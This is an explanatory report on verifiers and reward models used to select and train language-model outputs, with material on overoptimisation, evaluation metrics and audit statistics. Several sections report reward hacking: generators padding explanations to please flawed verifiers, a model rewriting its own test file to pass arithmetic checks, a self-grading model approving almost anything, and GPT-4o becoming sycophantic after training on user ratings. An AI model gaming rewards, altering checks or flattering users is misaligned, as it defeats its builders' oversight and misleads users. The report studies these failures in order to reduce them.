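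Another remedy is to sample candidates, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Gui and colleagues gave each candidate a weight of exp(λu), where u is its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. When λ is 0, all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, and when λ is very large, the top candidate is almost always chosen. With four candidates at evenly spaced ranks and λ = 4, the top one is chosen 74% of the time and the next 20%. This limits the damage from a single faulty score, but in this example it passes over the top candidate about a quarter of the time even when the verifier is right. In their tests, sampling worked about as well as limiting n, and it still required generating and scoring all 32 candidates.

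Some theory also supports not always picking the top-scoring candidate. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier work showing that best-of-n can stop improving as n grows if the generator rarely produces the best answers. That earlier work proposes a form of rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on its score.

A third approach is to score candidates cautiously. Suppose three verifiers give one completion 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, and another 0.75, 0.72 and 0.78. The first has the higher average, but if the system uses each completion's lowest score, the second wins. This protects against errors that only one or two of the verifiers make, but not against errors that all three share, which are common among verifiers built on the same base model. It also triples the computation needed for scoring and penalises good completions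 that are unusual. Two studies cited by Gui and colleagues reached different conclusions about such ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that cautious scoring almost entirely prevented the decline in best-of-n selection, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors but do not eliminate it. A single verifier can also be cautious. V and colleagues describe one that measures how uncertain it is about each word of its written check and penalises overconfident verdicts.

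Finally, the system can abstain when no candidate passes, but this protects users less as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the store has no suitable app for a query, so every candidate is bad, and the verifier accepts 10% of bad candidates. With one candidate, the system correctly shows nothing 90% of the time, but with 16 it does so only 19% of the time.

Getting back to 90% with 16 candidates would require a stricter cut-off, at which the verifier accepts no more than about 0.66% of bad candidates. If this cut-off also reduces the share of good candidates accepted from 90% to 50%, the ceiling rises from 69% to 95% for prompts where 20% of candidates are good, and from 8% to 43% where 1% are. But on the easier prompts, the system would then show nothing 17% of the time, up from less than 1%. A search box can fall back on popular past queries in those cases, so abstaining does less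 harm there than in a chatbot that has to give some answer.

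## What goes wrong when a generator is trained on the score

Best-of-n selection can only choose from what the generator already writes. If the generator writes a certain completion once in a million tries, best-of-100 returns it at most about once in 10,000 requests, however high its score. Training has no such limit, because each update changes what the generator writes. If every update made that completion 10% more likely, it would go from one in a million to near certainty in about 145 updates.

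A verifier can only reward text that the generator writes, but training can gradually lead the generator to write text it would almost never have produced at the start. Suppose a relevance verifier adds a little to the score each time a completion repeats a word from the query. The starting model might occasionally write "moon moon landing" and practically never "moon moon moon moon". Once training has made one repetition common, two repetitions appear often enough to be rewarded, and then three. The generator can end up writing text unlike anything in the verifier's training data, and nobody has measured the verifier's errors on such text.

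### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect. As in their tests of data size, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They optimised generators against smaller reward models trained on data labelled by the large one, and recorded both the smaller models' scores and the gold score during optimisation.

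They measured how far a generator had moved from the starting model by the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 2.4 for 1,000 candidates and still only 3.2 for 60,000. The gain in gold score over the starting model followed two different curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the smaller reward model's errors later reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, where the gain is 1.25. Raising n to 60,000 lowers the gain only to 1.16, because d grows slowly with n.

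Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far whatever the values of α and β. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to their number. If the formula held that far out, training for 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak would erase the whole gain.

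The best-of-n curve is well supported. The researchers chose it using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less certain. The researchers chose it because it fitted better than the other forms they tried, but it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size, but β fell steadily as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline and made it gentler. Training on more comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular.

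The generator's size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to upgrade the generator and keep the verifier. However, the researchers tested only two sizes, and they warn that the trends may break down for models capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately.

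The experiment probably understates the problem because its gold score is correct by definition, which excludes every case where human labels don't reflect what people wanted.

### Overoptimisation with DPO

Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the generator to exploit during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent overoptimisation for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

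Part of the explanation is the DPO loss, −log σ(z), where z is β times the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected texts. This loss shrinks as z grows, from 0.049 at z = 3 to 0.002 at z = 6, but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps widening the gap on pairs that the generator already ranks as labelled, including pairs that the verifier labelled wrongly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the ideal solution and doesn't restrain the generator before it gets there. IPO replaces the loss with (z − 1)², which is lowest at a fixed gap. The 2024 study found overoptimisation with IPO too, so a fixed target is not enough to prevent it.

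The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two completions change relative to each other. If training makes the preferred completion 7 times less likely and the rejected one 150 times less likely, the loss still falls. The lost probability goes to completions that appear in no pair and that the verifier may never have scored. Raheja and Pochhi list this problem, called likelihood displacement, among the consequences of training on a fixed dataset. They also cite a theorem that DPO needs data covering everything the generator might write, whereas reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best generator would write, because it scores the generator's new outputs.

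### Training against verifiers with known flaws

Builders usually can't tell whether a rising reward means better outputs, because they don't know the true quality of each output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute that quality exactly. The task is to explain access decisions, such as whether an AI agent may use a certain tool. A list of rules allows or blocks each request based on ten features, including the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can check them all. For each decision, it finds every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, and that would no longer settle it if any feature were dropped.

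An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Its recall is the largest share it cites of any single such reason. The true reward is the F1 of precision and recall, minus penalties for running too long or stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features settle a case. An explanation that cites exactly those three has an F1 of 1. If it also cites five irrelevant features, its precision falls to 3/8 while its recall stays at 1, so its F1 is 0.55.

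The researchers then built verifiers that each get one part of this wrong. Before any training, they measured each verifier's *selection error*, how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half an error. This is close to one minus the ranking accuracy used for best-of-n, except that a program wrote the test explanations to have known faults, such as padding with irrelevant features, that might be rare in a sample of ordinary outputs.

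They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The true reward on new rule lists started at 0.731.

| Verifier | What it rewards | Selection error | True reward at the end | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Cited features that settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Citing the features that matter, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
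| Outcome only | Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | The true reward, misreading 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | The same with 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Noise, 30% | The same with 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse | The true reward, confusing related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated | The true reward for a rule list with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
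| Language-model judge | The true reward, with Claude Haiku reading the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

(Two figures mean two runs. The judge's selection error comes from a different set of rule lists.)

The sufficiency verifier can't detect padding, because a set of features that settles the decision still settles it when more features are added. In the first run, the generator's average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations came to use fewer words, so a control for length would not have caught the padding. The recall-only verifier also led to padding, and its score ended at 0.974 while the true reward was 0.692.

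An app store could make the same mistake if it rewards a list of search suggestions for containing the query that the user eventually typed. The generator would then score higher by filling all ten places. To prevent this, the reward needs a term that falls when the list contains irrelevant suggestions.

The outcome-only verifier failed differently, by giving the model too little to learn from. The training method drew eight explanations per step, subtracted their average reward from each one's reward, and made those above average more likely. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so all eight explanations usually earned the same reward and none was above average. As a result, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. A safety verifier that passes every list from a well-behaved generator would cause the same problem.

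The language-model judge did no measurable harm. The researchers had informally expected trouble because the judge's average score at the start of training was 0.884, while the true reward was 0.731. But the judge ranked explanations mostly correctly, and the training method uses only score differences within each group of eight. The same reasoning explains why the coarse and outdated verifiers did little damage. The finding about the judge rests on one run, so it is weak evidence that language-model judges are safe in general.

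#### Predicting the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the damage, defined as the final true reward with the exact verifier minus the final true reward with the flawed one. They found that

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that provide any signal. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The fitted value was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. So for the same amount of misranking, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage. The researchers' explanation is that an optimistic verifier pays for some easy bad behaviour, and the generator moves towards it, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

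The final scores suggest that pessimistic errors are harmful too. With 15% or 30% noise, the model finished below where it started, about as low as with the sufficiency verifier. But while the sufficiency verifier's score was nearly perfect, the noisy verifiers' own scores were between 0.35 and 0.52 late in training, low enough that builders would have noticed something was wrong.

The evidence for the formula is weak. The researchers measured the selection errors behind it after the first set of runs had finished, so it describes those results and did not predict them. They then repeated the experiment with different software, a second base model and several other changes. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten new runs, and clearly more than chance in seven, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations for the difference,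 including numerical precision and the number of weights being trained, and none accounted for it. A model that started at 0.672 suffered almost no damage, while the same model with better initial training started at 0.764 and lost 0.087, which may mean that a generator needs some skill before it can exploit a verifier's flaw.

These results come from one narrow task and models of at most about 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried to train on 14 real access policies, the task was so easy that even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. They also tested the padded model on real policies it had not seen, and it had the highest F1 of all, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happens to score well there. Its precision was tied for the lowest, which a single overall score would have hidden.

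### Does a noisy verifier matter?

Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much verifier errors harm training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue that training tolerates them, and Arunkumar and colleagues give the paper's limit for harmless random errors as 15%. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) find that errors can merely delay training, stop it improving, or make it collapse. Arunkumar and colleagues also report that Mitsuhashi and colleagues added random errors to the rewards for grade-school maths problems and found false rejections more damaging than false acceptances.

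The main difference is between random and systematic errors. Suppose a verifier accepts a share t of good candidates and a share f of bad ones, and its mistakes are random. If a share p of the generator's candidates are good, its average reward is

f + (t − f) · p

If the verifier wrongly rejects 15% of good candidates and wrongly accepts 15% of bad ones, t is 0.85, f is 0.15, and the reward rises by 0.7 for every unit of p. The generator can still gain only by producing more good candidates, so training is slower but still improves it. A bad candidate accepted by chance will probably be rejected next time, so no particular kind of bad candidate is consistently rewarded.

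Egashira and colleagues studied a verifier that always gives the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. If it always accepts some type of bad output, that type earns as much as a correct answer and may be easier to produce. If it always rejects some type of good output, the generator learns to avoid that type. For example, if a safety verifier rejects every list of suggestions that mentions a crisis line, training teaches the generator to leave crisis lines out. Such rejections might only delay training when the generator has other good answers to move to, but do lasting harm when it has none. The study's results mean that a verifier's overall error rate can't be used to predict the effect of training against it. Most errors of learned verifiers are probably systematic in this way, since they come from cues such as repeated words.

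Whether random false rejections or random false acceptances hurt more should depend on how many candidates are good. If 90 of 100 candidates are good and both error rates are 15%, the verifier makes about 14 false rejections and one or two false acceptances. If only 10 are good, the counts are reversed. Grade-school maths is easy for current models, so most candidates in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' experiment may have been correct, which would help explain why false rejections hurt more. On hard prompts, where fewer candidates are good, false acceptances might well be worse.

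False rejections can also reduce the training signal from hard prompts. *TinyV* (2025), which studies false rejections in maths training, counts how often all the candidates for a prompt receive the same reward, since the generator learns nothing from those prompts. Suppose 5% of candidates are right and the system draws eight per prompt. About 34% of prompts then have at least one right answer, but if the verifier rejects 30% of right answers, only about 25% have one that it accepts.

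Two other differences in set-up matter: what the error rate applies to and the training settings. Plesner and colleagues' figure is for verdicts on whole answers, while Arunkumar and colleagues' noise affected each of ten features separately. At 15% per feature, 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading, so the serious damage at "15% noise" is unsurprising. In an earlier version of Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, a run with 15% noise collapsed to a true reward of 0.083. They attribute this to the lack of a cap on the size of each update, but that version also used half as many candidates per step and twice the learning rate.

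The other factor is what the generator learned in pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models trained on scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards without any labels. It traces the differences to pretraining, since Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of maths. After more pretraining on maths, Llama models behaved much more like Qwen ones. A weak reward signal may be enough to get a generator to use a skill it already has. An app store shouldn't assume that tolerance to noise in maths carries over to its own policy, which no base model has been trained on.

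### Checklist rewards

Asking the verifier several narrow questions instead of one broad one can reduce noise. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere, used a language model to turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. For a request to write three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the questions would cover the number of points, the subject and the forbidden word. A second language model answered each question, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

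If the errors on a checklist's K questions are independent, averaging the verdicts gives a variance of at most 1/(4K), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. But the score is still a weighted sum, so an answer can fail the one requirement that matters and still earn most of the reward. Checklists therefore suit formatting instructions better than a safety policy.

Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.9% on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check exactly. Here are the scores after 500 steps of training.

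| Verifier | One verdict per answer | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| 120 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| Exact program | – | 88.9% |

The checklist helped the weaker verifier but made little difference to the stronger one. The quality of the checklist questions mattered a good deal. In a shorter comparison with the smaller verifier, the model reached 75.1% with checklists it wrote itself, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and 85.9% with the true requirements.

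These results also bear on the dispute about noise, because they show that a verifier can look almost useless in an accuracy test and still provide a useful reward. When the smaller verifier judged whole answers from the starting model, it accepted only 48% of those that the program passed and 34% of those that the program failed. The difference, t − f, was just 0.14, yet training on these verdicts raised the score by 7 points. The errors were not all random, because the verifier also judged the content of answers, which the program ignores.

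#### When the generator grades itself

Dash and colleagues also tried using one model as both generator and verifier, which avoids running a second model. Because both roles share the same weights, training can increase the reward either by improving the model's answers or by making it approve more of them, and nothing in the reward favours better answers. Over 400 steps, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, which is consistent with the model having learned to approve almost anything.

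Their remedy has three parts.

1. The model also trains as a verifier on examples with trusted labels, so that it keeps being corrected when it wrongly says yes.
2. It trains on verdicts about its own recent answers. For each question, it votes several times. If at least 75% of the votes are yes, the example counts as a pass, and if at most 37.5% are, it counts as a fail. The researchers leave out the cases in between.
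3. A penalty reduces the rate of yes votes on questions where at least one vote was yes but the answer as a whole failed.

With the trusted labels, three votes per question and a mild penalty, the score after 100 steps was 75.6%. A stronger penalty gave 74.8%. Adding the model's own recent answers raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. These scores are an improvement over collapse but well below the 84% reached with a separate verifier over a longer run. The test of the remedy lasted 100 steps, whereas the collapse took place over 400, so the remedy may only postpone it.

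The comparison with a frozen copy may be more important. When the starting model served as a fixed verifier, the trained model scored 73.8%, which was neither a gain nor a loss. A builder who doesn't have a better verifier can therefore avoid the worst outcome by not updating the one in use.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

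The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

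The ratings probably measured whether users liked an answer, as intended. The live test measured much the same thing, so it couldn't reveal the problem. Apple's engagement reward carries a similar risk, since past downloads are weak evidence of whether a suggestion was good for somebody in distress. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of other changes in the update, so it doesn't measure how much harm such a reward does.

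### What reduces the damage

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but its measured benefits are small. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, generators trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score. They caution that this may depend on their settings. They also noticed that the training algorithm's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they could not say why.

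*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty on an arithmetic task where cheating was easy. The model had to return a program and the file of tests that would check it, so it could earn the reward by rewriting the tests. With β at 0, 0.001 or 0.01, it cheated in over 96% of cases.

The KL penalty strongly restrains outputs that the starting model almost never writes, such as gibberish, but only weakly restrains bad habits that the model already has. For example, suppose the starting model cheats 10% of the time. A generator that always cheats, in the same ways, has a KL divergence from the starting model of log 10, or about 2.3. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while a successful cheat earns a reward of 1. A much larger β would discourage the cheating but also discourage learning the task.

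Early stopping works only if builders can tell when quality peaks. The verifier's score keeps rising past that point, so they need gold labels at several stages of training. Reliably detecting a fall from 75% good outputs to 70% takes about 1,250 labels at each of the two stages compared. With a badly flawed verifier, quality may fall from the start, in which case it is better not to train on the score at all.

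Ensembles of verifiers gave mixed results in best-of-n selection. Training is a harder test because it keeps moving the generator towards text that all the verifiers accept, so the generator will tend to learn to exploit the errors they share.

The largest measured effect comes from a verifier that keeps learning during training. Damani and colleagues added a *discriminator*, a model that estimates the probability that an output came from a set of example answers rather than the generator, and continually retrained it on the generator's latest outputs. The reward was this probability if the output passed the ordinary check, and zero if it failed. On the arithmetic task, cheating fell to 1%, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating began to spread around step 30, then dropped back. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the discriminator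 learned to recognise it as the generator's output, so cheating was no longer rewarded.

Multiplying the two scores was essential here. When the researchers added them instead, a cheating answer still earned the reward for passing the tests.

They also trained a model to write stories that a language-model judge would prefer to human ones. Without the discriminator, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator made the stories much closer to human ones in tone and variety, and the judge preferred them almost as often as before.

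The method needs good examples to imitate. In the arithmetic task, another model wrote the examples and 10% of them cheated, so a few bad examples are tolerable. If most of them had cheated, the discriminator would have rewarded cheating. Training was also unstable at times. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between longer and shorter in response. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone worked better.

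An app store has plenty of examples because it can use the queries people finished typing. But a discriminator trained on them would reward common misspellings and penalize useful suggestions that nobody thinks to type.

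## How a verifier is checked and kept up to date

Builders check a verifier by comparing its scores with gold labels that they did not use to train or tune it. A verifier can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another. The right measure depends on whether the scores will filter outputs, pick the best of many, or train a generator.

### What each measure can show

*Pairwise accuracy*, or ranking accuracy, is how often the verifier gives the better of two candidates the higher score. It suits testing a verifier that chooses pairs for DPO, but the result depends heavily on the test pairs. If the bad answers are obviously bad, almost any verifier will do well, even one that can't tell which of two decent answers from the same generator is better.

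*Agreement with annotators* is the share of the verifier's accept-or-reject verdicts that match the annotators' verdicts. It measures performance at the cut-off the verifier will use, which is what matters for a filter. But it is misleading when one class is rare. If 1% of completions are unsafe, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with annotators 99% of the time.

*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen good candidate outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a verifier scores three good candidates 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two bad ones 0.7 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a good and a bad candidate, it orders four correctly, ties one and gets one wrong, so its AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on how common bad candidates are, so it can't show where to set the cut-off or what share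 of accepted candidates will be bad.

AUC also gives every pair equal weight, while best-of-n uses only the highest score. Suppose a verifier orders 100 good and 100 bad candidates perfectly, except that one bad candidate gets the top score. Its AUC is 0.99, but picking the highest-scoring candidate returns the bad one. For selection, builders should therefore evaluate the candidates that the verifier would pick. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this by computing accuracy and calibration on only the top-scoring answer to each question. Tail calibration, which compares the top few candidates with the average one, serves a similar purpose.

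### How well benchmarks predict results

A public benchmark is useful if training with the verifiers that score well on it leads to better outputs. The first RewardBench soon stopped meeting this standard. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench test for reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

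The new benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. In a test of 113 reward models, each model picked the best of 16 answers from the same generator on seven sets of tasks. The models' average benchmark scores correlated with their average results on these tasks at 0.87.

The benchmark predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator with 17 different reward models. The generator started at 54.1 on a set of nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. As long as they suited the generator, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced roughly the DPO result. The benchmark could therefore identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the generator had different starting points, even if both descended from the same base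 model. They also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used to train the generator. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the generator at all. The researchers advise applying the recipe of a top reward model to one's own base model and data.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the weak link with training. Reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of outputs that score above the generator's current average. If a verifier ranks a bad output above a good one but still scores the bad one below average, training usually makes the bad one less likely anyway. Errors on outputs that the generator almost never writes also have little effect at first.

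Some verifier errors even help training. When a generator often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes the best one, a verifier that scores both correctly can make training stall for a long time at the mediocre answer, which gains probability faster because it comes up more often. A verifier that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score avoids this, although the error lowers its pairwise accuracy like any other.

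The researchers tested this with 13 reward models and four small generators. They adjusted pairwise accuracy to ignore misrankings in which the bad outputs scored below the generator's average. The adjusted figure usually predicted the gain from training better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on the prompts used in training was a much better guide than accuracy on RewardBench 2. (Another reward model stood in for true quality in this study, so the correlations partly reflect that model's own errors.)

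A benchmark that matches the task can predict training results better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training one generator with each of 17 reward models and testing it on cultural knowledge and related tasks. The reward models' scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while their scores on a benchmark about culture explained more than 60%.

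Two verifiers with nearly identical benchmark scores can have opposite effects in training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B generator separately with two generative verifiers, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the generator kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B.

| Judge | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
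|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1%, 87.9%, 65.2% | 40.0%, 20.1%, 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7%, 88.5%, 65.1% | 59.0%, 36.7%, 62.4% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A generator trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists. When the researchers trained a judge to get both the verdict and the reasons right, its accuracy barely changed, but it gave unsound reasons less often, and generators trained with it improved more.

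This is plausible, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked whether a judge's reasons matched them, so the last column partly measures disagreement with Gemini. Second, Qwen3-14B is closely related to the generator, which may have helped, since Malik and colleagues found that shared lineage matters.

### The arithmetic of a small audit

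Public benchmarks predict training results poorly, so builders need to label some of their own generator's outputs. A few hundred labels can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1% and n is 300, this chance is about 5%, so 300 error-free checks rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, n error-free checks rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them.

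At the 0.65% unsafe rate of Apple's full model, an audit of 300 random prefixes would find nothing wrong 14% of the time.

How precisely a verifier's error rate can be estimated depends on how many cases could have revealed the error. Suppose people judge 300 random completions and only 12 are bad. If the verifier rejects all 12, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 22%, because the other 288 completions provide no evidence about it. Reporting counts as well as percentages helps readers see this uncertainty.

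*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows another way a clean result can mislead. Ray deliberately wrote faulty outputs and ran them through existing rule-based checks. One check accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to read the format of any of them, so it would presumably have rejected correct calls in that format too. A maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten gave the right value in running text without marking it as the final answer, which Ray's stricter rules count as wrong. Tests like this are good at finding particular flaws before training starts, but they don't show how often those flaws occur in real outputs.

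The meaning of an audit's result also depends on the number of candidates. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate of best-of-n by at most n times the false acceptance rate. If an audit shows that this rate is below 1%, the loss with 4 candidates is at most 4 percentage points. With 100 candidates, the limit is 100 points, so the same audit result provides no useful guarantee.

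#### Stratified sampling

Builders can estimate the rate of unsafe outputs more precisely with the same number of labels by dividing the outputs into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. Suppose the verifier flags 2% of an app store's suggestion lists as risky, and that 30% of the flagged lists and 0.1% of the rest are actually unsafe. The overall unsafe rate is then 0.7%. A simple random sample of 300 lists would contain about two unsafe ones on average, and its estimate of the unsafe rate would have a standard error of 0.48 percentage points.

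If people instead label 150 lists from each group, they find about 45 unsafe ones. To estimate the overall rate, the builders multiply each group's rate by its share of all lists and add the results. This reduces the standard error to 0.26 points, which would take about 1,000 labels with random sampling.

However, this sample provides less protection against unsafe lists that the verifier misses. The 150 unflagged lists will probably all be safe, but the unsafe rate among all unflagged lists could still be 2%. A team that is mainly worried about missed unsafe lists should label mostly unflagged lists.

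### Joining a few gold labels to many machine scores

Builders often want to know an average, such as the share of a generator's suggestions that are relevant. A verifier can score a huge number of suggestions, but its average may be wrong. Gold labels are trustworthy but few. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the gold labels to estimate the verifier's average error, then subtracts that error from the verifier's average over the large set:

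estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here f is the verifier's score, x̃₁ to x̃_N are the unlabelled outputs, and x₁ to xₙ are the outputs with gold labels y₁ to yₙ. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the 95% margin of error as

±1.96 · √( σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N )

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of 30,000 suggestions. On 300 gold-labelled suggestions, it wrongly accepts 24 and wrongly rejects 9, so it overcounts by 15, or 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is therefore 75%, with a margin of 3.7 percentage points. The 300 gold labels alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, and about 515 would be needed to match the margin of the combined estimate.

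The saving depends on how often the verifier is right. Suppose 0.7% of lists are unsafe and the verifier disagrees with people on 1.5%. The verifier's errors are then more common than unsafe lists, and the margin of error is about 1.5 times as wide as with gold labels alone. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes a version that gives machine scores less weight when they are less useful. With enough data, its margin is never wider than with gold labels alone.

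The method assumes that the gold-labelled outputs come from the same source as the unlabelled ones, and that the builders did not use the gold labels to train the verifier. It corrects only the average score, not individual scores. It can therefore make the measurement of a generator more accurate, but it does not make the verifier a better reward.

In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) applied the method to systems that retrieve a passage and use it to answer a question. They trained three small judges on questions and answers written by a language model. One judged whether the passage was relevant, another whether the answer followed from the passage, and the third whether the answer addressed the question. They then used human labels to correct the judges' average scores.

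The ARES paper tested the method on nine artificial systems for each of six datasets, with known success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. ARES ranked the nine systems using 300 human labels in total, while labeling 150 outputs from each system took 1,350. The ARES rankings were also closer to the true order, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the larger set of human labels. The judges without the correction averaged 0.88, so they contributed more of the improvement than the correction did.

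On real systems, the 95% intervals were 6 to 7 points wide and contained the true value at least 95% of the time. About 150 labels was the minimum for good results. The judges transferred poorly to other languages and to computer code, where the rank correlation fell to about 0.3.

On one set of conversations, a judge that was right only 62.5% of the time produced an estimate of 47.8%, close to the true 45.8%. Some of this was probably luck, because with 200 gold labels and a judge this inaccurate, the margin of error is around 8 points, wider than it would be with the labels alone. The team also used its human labels to decide when to stop training the judges, so the labels were not fully independent of the judges.

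Other studies have found modest savings in labels. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports that, on one set of tasks, earlier versions of the method reduced the interval to 93% or 91% of its usual width, and a new version reduced it to 85%. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a reduction to 85% is equivalent to needing about 28% fewer labels. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), with 5% of the items labelled, the intervals contained the true value about 89% to 95% of the time on three benchmarks.

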